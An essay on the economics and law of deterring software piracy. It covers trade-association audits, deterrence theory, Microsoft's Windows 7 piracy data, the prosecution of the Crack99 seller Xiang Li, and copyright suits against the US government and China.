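Stronger copy protection makes groups smaller, but the publisher has to cut its price to keep people from giving up, so it earns no more and also has to pay for the protection. Deterrence makes groups smaller without adding trouble for users. Each user still bears a total cost of $40, but the publisher now gets $32 of that instead of $20. Deterrence is profitable if it costs less than the extra $9,600 it brings in.

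The result on copy protection applies only if copiers can get around it with moderate trouble, as they could in the 1980s. If that trouble came to more than $10 per member, buying a $40 copy would be cheaper than sharing one. The publisher could then sell 800 copies for a total of $32,000, more than in any row of the table. The paper notes that strong enough protection would end sharing, but its conclusion about profits does not cover that case.

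The model also assumes that warnings make people share less. To test this, the researchers gave questionnaires to 130 MBA students and got 123 usable ones back. About half of the students first read a page on copyright law that described fines of up to $10,000, prison terms of up to a year, SPA's audits, and the harm that piracy did to software companies. All of them then rated four stories about an architect who copied an expensive program for his home, a relative, a colleague, and finally his whole office.

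Students who had read the page were 1.3 points less tolerant of copying, on a scale from 4 to 20, after the researchers adjusted for their general ethical views. This was a little over a third of the normal variation between students. Their ethical views predicted their answers much better than reading the page did. The study offers some evidence that warnings change what people consider acceptable, but the students were judging a fictional employee and faced no risk themselves. They also read about the law, the audits and the harm on the same page, so it is unclear which of these affected them.

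### Studies of firms and studies of students

*Strategic analysis of corporate software piracy prevention and detection* (Mishra, Santanam and Prasad, 2005) models the situation SPA and BSA faced as a game in which companies decide whether to pirate software and a coalition of vendors decides whether to investigate them. In this model, stricter penalties and higher payments to the coalition help the industry, while expensive audits and poor internal controls at companies hurt it. If more companies in an industry or country pirate software, all companies there will face inspections.

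The model supports the associations' practices of keeping the penalties and making accused firms do the counting. But it is a mathematical argument about how companies would behave if they calculated correctly, and it uses no data on how any company behaved. Companies often lacked the information to make these calculations, as Hertz did.

A 2005 survey by Higgins, Wilson and Fell examined what deterred 382 students at a university in the southeastern United States from pirating software. According to a summary by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, students were less likely to report piracy if they thought they would be caught, feel ashamed or face their family's disapproval. The severity of the punishment made no important difference.

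The survey is good evidence that the certainty of punishment matters to individuals, but weak evidence that its severity doesn't matter to firms. If companies responded like the individuals surveyed, BSA's radio advertisements about unhappy employees should have worked better than its warnings about $150,000 penalties. But a company has assets to lose and lawyers who will tell it how much, while a student copying a program at home has little reason to expect a federal lawsuit, however severe the law is.

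### What Microsoft's data showed

*The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy* (Athey and Stern, 2013) used data that computers running Windows 7 sent to Microsoft when they checked for updates, so Athey and Stern did not have to guess how much software people use. The sample covered 10 million machines in 95 countries in 2011 and 2012. Both were consulting researchers at Microsoft, and Athey also had a long-term consulting relationship with the company.

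Every copy of Windows needs a product key. The researchers counted a machine as pirated if, at every check, its key was leaked, abused or didn't belong on that machine, such as a Dell key on another maker's computer. By this measure, about 25 percent of the machines were pirated. The rate was below 3 percent in Japan and near 80 percent in Georgia, and the United States had one of the lowest rates. This suggests that BSA's formula didn't create the broad difference BSA reported between high-piracy and low-piracy countries, though its rates for particular countries may be wrong.

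The study also tested whether blocking the Pirate Bay, a website that people used to find pirated files, reduced piracy. Britain, India and Finland blocked it at different times during the period, and the rate of piracy among newly observed machines didn't fall noticeably in any of them compared with similar countries. But blocking a website is very different from auditing a company, because it doesn't threaten the people who install pirated software, and it leaves other sources available.

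The data barely covers under-licensing. Athey and Stern left out customers with volume licenses, which is how large companies usually buy Windows, because they couldn't tell when such a customer had exceeded its contract. They treated a key sold in a shop as abused only if more than 100 copies of it appeared in Microsoft's records, so the firm from earlier examples, with its 50 unlicensed copies, would have counted as legitimate. The study covers individuals and organizations without a direct contract with Microsoft, so the best measurements of piracy exclude most of the companies that audits targeted.

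### Were firms afraid?

The most direct evidence about companies is Wasch's recollection. He believed that some of the big vendors' sales in the mid-1990s happened because corporate customers "were afraid and licensed up," and he imagined a small accounting firm in Wichita, Kansas, worrying that an informer would call one of the associations. He also said that companies had much less legal software between 1988 and 1992 than in 2004, when reports of serious piracy at large companies had dried up.

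Wasch was well placed to know how accused companies reacted, and the Hertz offer supports him, but other companies had no reason to contact him, so he had less insight into why they bought software. He might also have missed tips about Microsoft programs at large companies, which weakens his point about those companies. Microsoft had left SPA's program in 1992 and rejoined only in the two months before the workshop. BSA pursued cases for Microsoft in the meantime, so such tips would probably have gone to BSA.

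Wasch himself also pointed to bundling, the sale of the main programs with new computers. Bundling can greatly lower the piracy rate even if people's copying habits don't change. For example, if an office has 100 computers with five programs on each, and 30 copies of every program are unlicensed, then 150 of its 500 copies are unlicensed, or 30 percent. If the office replaces its computers and two of the programs come with the new ones, the rate falls to 18 percent, even though people copy the other three as before.

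Fear of an audit would lead an office to stop copying every program covered by the threat, while bundling would reduce copying only of programs sold with computers. Wasch still heard about a few unlicensed Adobe programs in large companies' graphics departments. Those programs didn't usually come with the computer, which fits bundling slightly better, but it's also possible that large companies had cleaned up after audits and missed one small department.

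### Other reasons to pay

Price might explain the decline in piracy if companies found software too expensive in the 1980s but reasonable later. Piracy should then be more common for expensive programs and in poorer countries. Windows piracy partly fits this pattern, since over 70 percent of it involved Ultimate, the most advanced edition. But pirates pay nothing for any edition, so they might choose the most advanced one regardless of price, and Athey and Stern doubted that selling a basic version cheaply would reduce piracy much. In their data, national income had no significant effect on piracy once they accounted for the quality of a country's legal and economic institutions and its internet service. Moscow and Sydney had similar incomes per person, but the piracy rate was 56 percent in Moscow and 15 percent in Sydney.

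That comparison suggests that law matters in a broad sense, though Russia and Australia differ in many ways besides their courts. Price alone can't explain how American companies behaved. A firm that considered $495 a fair price for 1-2-3 could still have saved money by buying one copy for ten people. Something else had to stop it, whether conscience, fear or inconvenience.

Athey and Stern found that Windows piracy was much more common on computers that left the factory without Windows, and on machines from small manufacturers and assemblers, as we would expect if bundling reduces piracy. But some buyers may have chosen a bare machine because they intended to pirate Windows, so we can't tell from the data how much piracy bundling prevented. For companies, bundling seems the strongest alternative to enforcement as an explanation for the fall in piracy, because it affected the programs that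 offices copied most and because Wasch accepted this explanation despite having every reason to credit his own campaign.

Site licenses, which cover a whole organization for one fee, could also have reduced piracy by making previously illegal copies legal. If they were responsible, unlicensed use should have fallen most at large companies and much less at the small offices that Schachter advised. By 2006, most of BSA's settlements came from small businesses, which fits this explanation but also fits the idea that large companies had more to fear. The two explanations overlap, since a company might buy a site license to stop worrying about audits.

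Sometimes a change in license terms alone could change the measured piracy rate. One speaker at the workshop described a company with 1,000 employees in New York and 1,000 in Australia. Under Microsoft's terms at one time, the Australians could use the New Yorkers' copies of Word while the New Yorkers slept, so 2,000 people needed only 1,000 licenses. Counting programs per computer would have made half the company's copies of Word look pirated.

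Support and updates give a customer something a copied disk doesn't. If this was why companies paid, we would expect them to have pirated programs that needed little help and bought the ones that needed a lot. Schachter said the manual was part of the protection in the early 1990s, but people in a small office could share it. Microsoft later gave security updates even to users with leaked keys, which made updates a weak reason to buy Windows.

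Still, companies say that security matters to them. In BSA's survey of 2,300 IT managers for its 2018 report, 54 percent listed lower security risk among the main benefits of licensed software, 43 percent listed less legal risk, and 19 percent listed less disruption from audits. BSA was promoting the connection between pirated software and viruses at the time, and the survey asked about benefits rather than what had made anyone buy a license. Even so, legal risk came second, so managers still had it in mind.

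Online activation, which Microsoft made standard in Windows XP in 2001, makes a program check its key with the vendor over the internet. It should stop casual copying between colleagues but not people who look for a cracked copy or a leaked key. Athey and Stern's Windows 7 data fits this prediction, since 12 keys accounted for over 90 percent of the piracy they observed. Microsoft had issued one of those keys to the computer maker Lenovo about three months before Windows 7 went on sale, and it reached the internet within days. Microsoft gave Lenovo a new key, and computers using the old one got a black background and a warning every 30 minutes. Websites soon explained how to remove both.

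But the data starts ten years after activation was introduced and excludes volume customers and keys copied fewer than 100 times, so it can't show whether activation reduced copying in offices.

Subscriptions prevent copying more fully when the software runs on the vendor's computers, because the customer has no program to copy. By 2017, according to IDC, online services delivered 22 percent of the world's software functions. If these services reduced piracy, the piracy rate should have fallen faster as they spread. The American rate did fall faster, by about 0.7 points a year from 2011 to 2017 compared with about 0.4 points a year from 2003 to 2011, but IDC also revised its price estimates in 2011, so the two periods may not be comparable. Neither activation nor online subscriptions were common in the mid-1990s, when Wasch thought companies bought licenses out of fear, so neither can explain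 those purchases.

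## Why did the threat move established firms but not criminal pirates?

Established firms usually had more to lose in court than they saved by copying, and they employed people who could report them. Many commercial pirates had little money for a court to take, and some lived where American courts had no power over them. These differences explain why an audit demand wouldn't have worked on a pirate, but they don't fully explain why firms bought licenses, because SPA and BSA probably contacted only a small fraction of the firms that copied software.

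### What a calculating firm would do

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) treated lawbreaking as an economic choice. He assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. In his account, criminals don't need unusual motives, because their costs and benefits differ from other people's.

In its simplest form, the theory is that a threat deters someone when

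*chance of getting caught × loss if caught > gain from the offense*

For the firm with 50 unlicensed copies of three $600 programs, the gain is the $30,000 it didn't spend on licenses. Dividing that by the loss gives the chance of getting caught above which buying is cheaper than copying:

| What the firm pays if caught | Total | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|
| SPA's early terms: retail price plus new licenses | $60,000 | 50% |
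| Triple the retail price plus new licenses | $120,000 | 25% |
| Statutory maximum for willful copying plus new licenses | $480,000 | 6% |

The simple rule treats a 50 percent chance of losing $60,000 and a 6.25 percent chance of losing $480,000 as equally bad, since each costs $30,000 on average. The owner of a small business might feel very differently about them, because only the larger loss would close the business. Becker allowed for this by comparing utilities, the value people place on outcomes, instead of sums of money. Someone who gains Y from an offense, and has a chance p of a punishment as bad as a fine of f, expects a utility of

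*p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)*

where U is the utility of the amount in brackets. It follows that if people dislike risk, raising the punishment by some percentage deters them more than raising the chance of conviction by the same percentage. If they like risk, the chance matters more.

Studies of seven major American felonies found that offenders usually responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment, which Becker took as a sign that they liked risk. The students in WIPO's summary also cared more about detection than severity. A rare but ruinous lawsuit could therefore frighten a cautious firm but have little effect on a habitual offender who faced the same odds.

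Rare, heavy punishment is also cheap. Becker pointed out that catching more offenders takes more police and judges, while a bigger fine mostly moves money from the offender to someone else. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and fine them enormous sums. SPA's domestic program was a little like this, since it filed one or two lawsuits a year under a law that allowed very large awards.

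Most firms probably faced a risk below even the 6 percent in the table. SPA acted against 747 organizations in 1992, which would be 6 percent of offenders only if no more than about 12,000 organizations nationwide were under-licensed. A firm that copied for five years would have run the risk five times, which raises that limit to about 60,000. The true number was almost certainly higher, given that Schachter found several such offices among his own clients. In addition, most of SPA's actions in 1992 were warning letters rather than audits. A firm that knew these odds and cared only about money would have kept copying.

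### Why firms bought licenses anyway

The average chance of detection is misleading because a large firm had many more potential informers than a small one. Suppose that everyone at a firm knows about the copying, and that one in every 500 employees who leave reports it. If a ten-person office loses four people over three years, the chance of a report is about 0.8 percent. If a company of 1,000 loses 400, the chance is about 55 percent. I made up the reporting rate, but at any low rate a large company would be much more likely to be reported. SPA's penalty rose in proportion to the number of copies, so buying the software would become worthwhile for either firm at the same 50 percent chance of detection, which only the large firm would face.

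The informant's testimony and the vendor's sales records also made a report easy to prove, so detection usually led to a payment, which is not true of most crimes.

The people who made decisions about software at a large company often had little to gain from copying. In the example, the $30,000 belongs to the shareholders. An office manager who allowed the copying gets none of it but may take the blame when the letter arrives. If the manager gains almost nothing, even a tiny chance of detection is enough to deter them.

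Grad said at the Computer History Museum workshop that senior people put things right once they knew about the copying. The copying he knew of happened lower down, where somebody wanted to save money in a departmental budget. A department head with a tight budget gains from copying, so the threat worked best once the matter reached someone above that department.

SPA's educational material focused on the same point. Wasch remembered going to Bogotá to film an 11-minute video with actors from Latin American television. In it, a chief executive discovers that his company has unlicensed software just as the "software police" arrive, and asks his staff, "How could you guys have let me down like this?" The video presented copying as something employees do to their boss, which gave the boss a reason to forbid it and the employees a reason to worry about their jobs.

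Another workshop speaker, unnamed in the transcript, said big companies "wanted to be legal in the aggregate" and put up with small lapses. SIIA's 2004 policy favored such companies. Wasch said SIIA no longer pursued companies that were 85 percent legal, only those that copied knowingly. If the 50 unlicensed copies were among 500 at a firm, the firm would be 90 percent licensed, and SIIA would probably leave it alone. If they were among 60, the firm would be 17 percent licensed. Hertz, at 96 percent, would not have qualified for an audit under the 2004 policy.

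A press release about a settlement could also embarrass a company in front of its customers. One speaker thought companies felt some sympathy with the vendors because they didn't want their own customers "ripping them off, either." Companies wanted support and updates, which gave them another reason to pay.

Firms also had reason to believe these vendors would sue. One speaker contrasted them with publishers such as Dow Jones and McGraw-Hill, which had kept the same customers for decades and didn't want to take them to court. The founders of personal computer software companies had no such long relationships with their customers, and he said they were aggressive enough to cause some backlash.

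All of this evidence comes from people who sold software or represented those who did. Grad's account also weakens the claim that fear drove compliance, since he described companies that corrected their mistakes before any trade association demanded an audit. If he was right, some of the compliance that Wasch attributed to fear would have happened as soon as a senior manager noticed the problem, and the letter may have been useful mainly for bringing it to a manager's attention.

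### Small firms and the limits of a fine

The owner of a ten-person office often chooses the software and keeps any money saved on it, and so has less reason to be careful than a corporate manager. Few people can report the copying.

Copyright law partly makes up for this by setting awards per title. If ten people share one copy of each of the three programs, the office saves $16,200 by not buying 27 more copies. The statutory maximum plus the missing licenses would cost it $466,200, so a 3.5 percent chance of having to pay would be enough to deter it.

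A court can't collect money that a firm doesn't have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies this in a model of accidents. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. Shavell calls people judgment-proof if they can't pay the full award, even if they have some assets. In his model, people with very few assets take no care to avoid harming others, and people with more assets take more care.

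The same reasoning applies to deliberate copying. Suppose the firm with 50 unlicensed copies owed the full $480,000:

| Assets a court could reach | Most the firm can lose | Chance needed to deter copying |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $480,000 | 6% |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 30% |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | 50% |
| $30,000 or less | $30,000 or less | no chance is high enough |

A firm worth $60,000 therefore fears the statutory maximum no more than SPA's settlement terms. The maximum award for willful copying is five times that for ordinary copying, but the difference hardly matters to such a firm.

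The table is too pessimistic about some small businesses. An owner who has spent 20 years building up a practice also loses future income, clients and reputation if it fails. Gaertner, the Texas architect who settled with BSA, had a profitable business that he wanted to keep. The table is more accurate for a firm that its owner can close and quickly reopen under a new name, especially if it is a limited company and creditors can't reach the owner's house.

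Shavell discussed several remedies, some of which a vendor could write into a contract. One is to accept only customers with a minimum amount of assets, though he noted that this also excludes people who would have been willing to pay for the harm they were likely to cause. Another is to require liability insurance, because people with few assets rarely buy it voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70 percent of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne. But insurance can make its buyers careless if the insurer can't see what they are doing. A third is to make a richer party, such as a parent company, liable as well, which helps if that party can control the offender. For people whom no money award would deter, Shavell's last resort was criminal punishment, above all prison.

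### Pirates who sold copies

Most commercial pirates escaped the civil threat because they weren't caught or couldn't pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, argued that economists had confused "disappearing" defendants, whom nobody catches, with judgment-proof ones, who can't pay. A larger award doesn't make pirates easier to find or give them more money.

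The Long Island rental firm that SPA beat at trial went bankrupt and couldn't pay the judgment. The win may still have stopped the rentals, but it couldn't deter other rental firms by threatening them with the loss of money they didn't have. SPA also had to pay for the trial with income from companies like Hertz.

Individuals were an even worse target. Wasch said there was no money in pursuing people who copied games, because SPA would have had to go after them in their homes. SPA did once sue a 15-year-old boy in San Francisco. The case settled, and his mother made him write SPA a note. A court probably could not have collected much from him.

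SPA had more success against "hard disk loaders," computer shops that loaded unlicensed programs onto new machines to win sales. A shop has an address and stock, so SPA could sue it, as it had sued The Clone Store in 1988. SPA also took these cases to the Justice Department and the FBI. Wasch was pleased with their help but said it was hard to persuade the FBI to move agents from drug raids to software piracy cases.

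SPA failed abroad because there were too many pirates. In the mid-1990s its largest members pressed it to fight piracy overseas, and Wasch called following their advice his biggest mistake in this area. SPA spent $250,000 pursuing "a few pirates in Malaysia," but "there were hundreds more ready to take their place." At 1992 rates, 14 American organizations paid SPA about that much in settlements in an average year.

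Pirate sellers were also easy to replace, which is a separate problem from detecting them or making them pay. When an American firm stopped copying software, nobody took over its copying, but when a stall selling counterfeit disks closed, its customers went to the next stall. Anyone with a disk copier could enter the trade, so closing a few stalls changed who sold the copies more than it changed the number sold. Wasch concluded that only Microsoft could afford to fight piracy in Asia and other poorer regions.

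### Xiang Li and the arrest on Saipan

The case of Xiang Li shows how much criminal law could add. From Chengdu, China, Li ran Crack99, a website that sold cracked engineering software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced To 12 Years In Prison For Cyber-Theft And Piracy* (2013), he made over 700 sales to more than 400 customers between April 2008 and June 2011. They lived in at least 28 American states and over 60 foreign countries, and some worked for foreign governments.

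Several vendors demanded that Li stop, and one threatened him with prosecution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2013), which argued for a long sentence, says he told undercover agents that he ignored such notices and deleted them. He had little reason to do otherwise. His site sold about 550 titles, so the owners could have claimed up to $82.5 million in statutory damages if they had all sued. Investigators traced a little over $60,000 in payments to him, though they could see only some American payment services. The vendors would have had to find whatever was left of that money in China.

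Other kinds of enforcement changed how Li worked but did not stop him. He preferred to send files over the internet because American customs officers might seize disks in the mail, and he took wire transfers because PayPal banned the sale of cracked software. He also provided the support a vendor normally would. He and his customers exchanged more than 25,000 emails, many about installing the programs, although he told buyers they would get no updates. A firm's need for technical help was therefore weaker protection against piracy than it seemed.

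Li was easy to identify because he advertised openly, answered email, and had customers wire money to him or an associate in Chengdu, but living in China protected him. Undercover agents began buying from him in January 2010 and paid $8,615 for programs worth over $1 million at retail. They then convinced him that they were American counterfeiters who could resell his copies for much more than he charged. In June 2011 he flew to Saipan, a US territory, to deliver software, counterfeit packaging and 20 gigabytes of data stolen from a defense contractor, and the agents arrested him at a hotel. David Locke Hall, one of the prosecutors, told CNN (2017) that this meeting was the riskiest moment of the operation.

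Li pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit criminal copyright infringement and wire fraud, which carried up to 25 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Pleads Guilty To $100 Million Internet Software Piracy Conspiracy*. Prosecutors asked for 210 months, and in June 2013 the court imposed 144. *Chinese national sentenced to 12 years in prison for cyber theft, piracy*, an announcement by U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which investigated him, called this one of the longest sentences ever for criminal copyright infringement. Another defendant in the same district had received 46 months for selling $5.9 million worth of consumer software.

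Li's sentence depended heavily on the retail price of the software. Prosecutors valued it at over $100 million by adding up the list prices of the programs in a sample of 144 sales and those Li brought to Saipan. About three quarters of that came from 20 copies of one design program, Catia, at $3.8 million each. Li's lawyers wanted the court to look at what he earned. The prosecutors answered that a thief who sold the Hope Diamond for $25 would still have stolen a diamond insured for $250 million. But unlike a museum that lost its diamond, the vendors still had their programs. Few people who paid Li a few hundred dollars would have paid the vendor millions, so the $100 million is a poor measure of lost sales, much like SPA's old loss figures.

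A prison term can deter someone who has no assets, because he can still lose years of his life. Suppose Li valued his freedom at $50,000 a year, or $600,000 for the 12-year sentence. If he kept all of the $60,000, a 10 percent chance of prison would have cancelled out his gain. He told one customer that he kept only 10 percent of the profits and needed the rest to pay the experts who did the cracking. If so, a 1 percent chance would have been enough. Li evidently thought his chance was even lower, or never considered it. He told a probation officer that probably ten million people in China did illegal things with software, and that some people there saw it as "fine and normal."

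The lesson of the case for other sellers in China was to avoid American territory. Prosecutors argued that a long sentence would warn foreign thieves of severe consequences "if they should ever find themselves a defendant" in an American court. Li became a defendant there only because he flew to American territory. As far as the prosecutors knew, he was the first Chinese citizen the United States had caught and prosecuted for cybercrimes committed entirely from China. Prison also kept Li from selling for several years, but it did not reduce the supply of cracked software. The prosecutors described loose groups, mostly in China and Russia, that cracked the programs and posted them on web forums, where any other middleman could get them.

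Li's American customers, who made more than a third of the purchases, were easier for the courts to reach. Wronald Best, chief scientist at a Kentucky company that supplied the military, received a year in prison for obtaining over $2.3 million worth of stolen software from Chinese and Russian sellers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2013). He had exchanged more than 260 emails with Li. Cosburn Wedderburn, a NASA engineer who bought twelve programs, also pleaded guilty. Both men had careers to lose and lived within reach of the courts, but those risks don't deter people who think they won't be detected.

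### What legal deterrence needs

Taken together, the cases suggest that a legal threat prevents copying only when most of these conditions hold:

1. Someone outside the offender's control, such as a former employee, is reasonably likely to learn of the copying and report it.
2. The owner can prove who made or used the copies.
3. A court has power over the offender or the offender's property.
4. The offender could lose much more than the copying is worth, whether in money, reputation or freedom.
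5. The offender believes that the owner or a prosecutor will act.
6. Other people aren't ready to take the offender's place.

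## What happened when the unlicensed user was a government or a firm it sheltered?

A government agency that copies software is easy to find and has plenty of money, and its staff can report it as easily as anyone else's. But sovereign immunity bars lawsuits against a government unless it has consented or an exception applies. The United States has consented to copyright suits against itself but limited what the copyright owner can win.

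### The terms on which the United States can be sued

Under section 1498(b) of the federal judicial code, reprinted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*, a copyright owner's only remedy for infringement by the federal government is to sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation," including the minimum statutory damages. The owner has the usual three years to sue, but that period is paused while the agency considers a written claim. The same rule covers contractors who copy with the government's authorization, so the owner can't sue the contractor instead. Section 1498 excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

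The government can therefore, in effect, take a license without the owner's permission and pay for it later. The owner can't get a court order to stop the copying, or extra damages if the copying was willful.

If a federal office had the 50 unlicensed copies from earlier examples, the owners could recover about the $30,000 that the licenses would have cost, which is more than the $2,250 minimum in statutory damages for three titles. A private firm could owe up to $450,000. Like a firm that owed only actual damages, the office would have little financial reason to buy licenses before it was caught.

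### The Navy's 429,000 copies

Bitmanagement, a small German company, sold BS Contact Geo, a program for viewing 3D models. The US Navy wanted it for a system that let engineers look around virtual versions of its bases. The Navy bought one license in 2006, 100 in 2008 and 18 in 2012, according to the Federal Circuit's 2021 appeals ruling in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*.

Bitmanagement normally made each user contact it for a key that worked on one computer. The Navy couldn't approve that on its secure intranet, and Bitmanagement replied that it was "open for any licensing scheme that suits the US Navy better." It supplied keys that worked on any machine, and later an installer for mass deployment. In 2011 it offered three ways to track licenses, the loosest being a list in a word-processing document. The Navy chose the strictest, a server running the Flexera license manager,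 which would limit simultaneous users to the number of licenses the Navy held.

In July 2013 the Navy began installing the program across its network, and eventually more than 429,000 computers had it. Each copy had two parts, a standalone program and a web browser plugin, and Flexera never monitored the plugin. As a result, nothing limited the number of plugin users, and there was no record of how many more licenses the Navy should buy.

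Bitmanagement sued in 2016. The trial court ruled for the government, finding that Bitmanagement's friendly emails about the rollout had given the Navy an unwritten license to install the program everywhere. In 2021 the Federal Circuit accepted that finding but held that Flexera tracking was a condition of the license. Courts usually presume that a license term is a covenant rather than a condition, but the judges thought tracking was the only plausible reason Bitmanagement would let the Navy copy its product for free. Without it, the copying was infringement. Judge Newman wrote that Bitmanagement had hoped for wide installation, "but not as a gift to the United States." She agreed with the result but saw no license at all.

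Bitmanagement then asked for $200 for every installed copy. The trial court instead asked what the two sides would have agreed on in 2013 if they had negotiated a license for the use the Navy actually made of the program. The Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025) approved the result:

| | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitmanagement's claim: every installed copy | 429,567 | $200 | $85,913,400 |
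| Court's award: individual users found in the logs | 597 | $200 | $119,400 |
| Court's award: extra licenses for simultaneous use | 100 | $350 | $35,000 |

The award came to $154,400, or about 36 cents per installed copy, eight and a half years after the company sued.

The award is defensible as an estimate of what Bitmanagement lost. The company was selling only a few licenses a year, its revenue was falling by about half, and customers had a free alternative. The Navy's logs were incomplete, but the court filled the missing year with the highest count from the other two. Bitmanagement also took a risk with an all-or-nothing claim. It argued that having the program ready on nearly half a million computers was valuable to the Navy. The trial judge found the idea attractive, but the company never put a price on that value.

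The award against the Navy is a weak deterrent, but federal limits on damages only partly explain why it was low. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, a local body that those limits did not protect, bought 3,663 licenses for a program called RUMBA and installed it on 6,007 computers. A jury awarded the vendor, Wall Data, $210,000, or about $90 for each extra copy, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2006. The Federal Circuit distinguished that case because its license charged for each computer. By 2013 the Navy had a license that charged for simultaneous users, so copies that nobody opened had no obvious price.

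### An agency that counted its own copies

In 2013 the Defense Department paid about $1 million to license Tetra, 4DD's program for combining medical records from many databases. The license covered 64 processor cores and 50 users and allowed one backup copy. Tetra could normally alert 4DD when someone activated a copy, but the department couldn't allow that on its networks for security reasons. 4DD therefore had to trust the government to count its own copies, according to the Court of Federal Claims' *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2023). An AI developer that put weights on a military network would probably have to trust the government's count too.

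The official responsible for counting installations had asked 4DD to build a website to track them, but she never looked at it. She asked the project's chief engineer whether he needed more licenses and assumed he was under the limit. The engineer had skimmed past the ban on copying. Meanwhile, the contractor adapting Tetra made thousands of copies, many by cloning virtual machines.

When 4DD complained, the two sides began a "true-up," much like one of BSA's self-audits. While the official was looking for copies, the engineer had the ones in a government test center deleted without telling her. The official later gave 4DD a figure of 64 cores for that center, but she admitted at trial that she had made it up as a placeholder. The parties settled on 168 extra cores at the contract price of $10,447 each, about $1.76 million. 4DD had asked for the list price of $24,000, but the contracting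 officer told its representatives that they could "fight it out in court" to get that.

4DD sued the government in August 2015 for more than $5 billion. The trial court found that the government had exceeded its license by 290,334 cores and 171,421 users. It awarded $12.7 million and separately ordered about $1.1 million in sanctions for the destroyed evidence. Even if the whole award is attributed to the excess cores, it comes to about $44 per core, compared with the $10,447 the government had paid for each core it admitted to.

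That comparison is somewhat unfair to the court, because the contractor's team had about 60 people and most of the copies were by-products of testing. The judge did not think the law required payment of $184 million for "seat licenses with no value." Charging by the copy can produce a bill with little relation to use, as can Oracle's claim that a database occupies every server it could move to.

In July 2026 the Federal Circuit set the award aside and sent the case back in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026). It held that the trial court was wrong to assume that the negotiators in an imagined 2013 negotiation would have known that the government would later abandon Tetra, an assumption that weakened 4DD's bargaining position. It also struck out $150,000 that the trial court had based on the private-sector maximum for willful infringement. But it agreed that 4DD had no automatic right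 to the prices in its contract. The law firm Wiley's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) warned vendors that the government often has the advantage in these imagined negotiations. By September 4DD had asked the full court to rehear the case (Lyskawa, *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award*, 2026).

### Why Apptricity did better

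The largest payment to a vendor in these disputes came from a settlement before trial. In 2004 the Army chose Apptricity, a small Texas company, to supply software for tracking troops and equipment. The license covered five servers and 150 devices, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Government Caught Pirating Military Software, Settles For $50 Million*. Managing IP reported that Apptricity learned of the unlicensed use in 2009, when an Army program director said publicly that thousands of devices had the software. Apptricity claimed payment for about 100 servers and 9,000 devices. In November 2013 the Justice Department and the Army settled for $50 million.

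Apptricity's announcement, *U.S. Government Pays Apptricity $50M For Copyright Infringement*, described the sum as a fraction of the software's contract value. The payment also covered licenses for future use, so only part of it was compensation for past copying, but it was still more than 300 times what Bitmanagement got for many more copies. Few people had opened Bitmanagement's software, which gave the Navy the advantage in a hypothetical negotiation. The Army, however, had used Apptricity's program in the Middle East and after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, and still needed it, so Apptricity could show heavy use at prices the Army had already agreed to.

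Apptricity also had reasons to settle. Much of the use was overseas, and section 1498 excludes claims that arise abroad, so a court might not have counted many of the devices. Apptricity also wanted to keep its customer. Dozens of defense executives had complained privately to Breaking Defense (2013) about the government taking their intellectual property, but none would complain on the record, for fear of annoying the Pentagon. The known cases are therefore probably a small sample. Cases that reach court can also fail on procedure. In March 2026 an appeals court rejected a claim over software for Army veterinarians, partly because the vendor, HealtheState, had not clearly stated how much it was owed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Software Company Loses Bid to Revive Contract, Copyright Claims* (2026).

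### State governments in the US

The 50 states are better protected than the federal government. Congress tried to remove their immunity from copyright suits in 1990, but the Supreme Court held that attempt invalid in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020). Frederick Allen had filmed the salvage of Blackbeard's flagship off North Carolina, and the state had put some of his videos and photographs online. The justices ruled that Congress could remove the states' immunity only to remedy unconstitutional conduct. They found that Congress had too little evidence of deliberate copying by states to justify so broad a law, but left room for a narrower one.

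If a state university had the 50 unlicensed copies, the vendors could probably get a court order to make officials stop using them, but no copyright damages unless the state agreed to be sued. The vendors could still sue for breach of contract where state law allows it, or refuse to renew. Their leverage over a state therefore depends more on the state's need for support and updates than on copyright law.

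### Foreign states and their property

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from lawsuits in American courts, with exceptions. The exception that matters most to software vendors covers commercial activity with a sufficient link to the United States. Courts decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature rather than its purpose, so a ministry that buys software is acting commercially even if it wants the software for policing.

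A vendor that wins a judgment against a foreign state must still collect it. In the United States, the vendor can seize the state's property only if the state uses it commercially there, and generally only if it was used in the activity the lawsuit was about. The vendor cannot seize embassies, and usually cannot seize central bank reserves. It can ask the foreign country's own courts to enforce the judgment, but those courts are part of the state it sued. A company that a state merely supports has no such immunity, and a court will treat it as a state body only if the state directly owns a majority of its shares.

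CYBERsitter, a family business in Santa Barbara, California, made a program that parents used to block websites. In May 2009 China ordered computer makers to include a filter called Green Dam with every new computer from July. In June, researchers at the University of Michigan analyzed Green Dam and found lists of blocked terms copied from CYBERsitter's product, along with an old CYBERsitter news bulletin, evidently copied by mistake. China dropped the general requirement that summer, after the computer industry and foreign governments objected.

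In January 2010 CYBERsitter sued China, two Chinese developers and seven computer makers, including Sony, Lenovo and Toshiba, in a federal court in California. It claimed $2.2 billion, roughly the price of 56 million copies at $40 each. China could have argued that only a government tells manufacturers what to install. CYBERsitter would have replied that anyone can distribute a copied program. China never sent a lawyer to argue this and only wrote to the State Department asking for the case to be dismissed.

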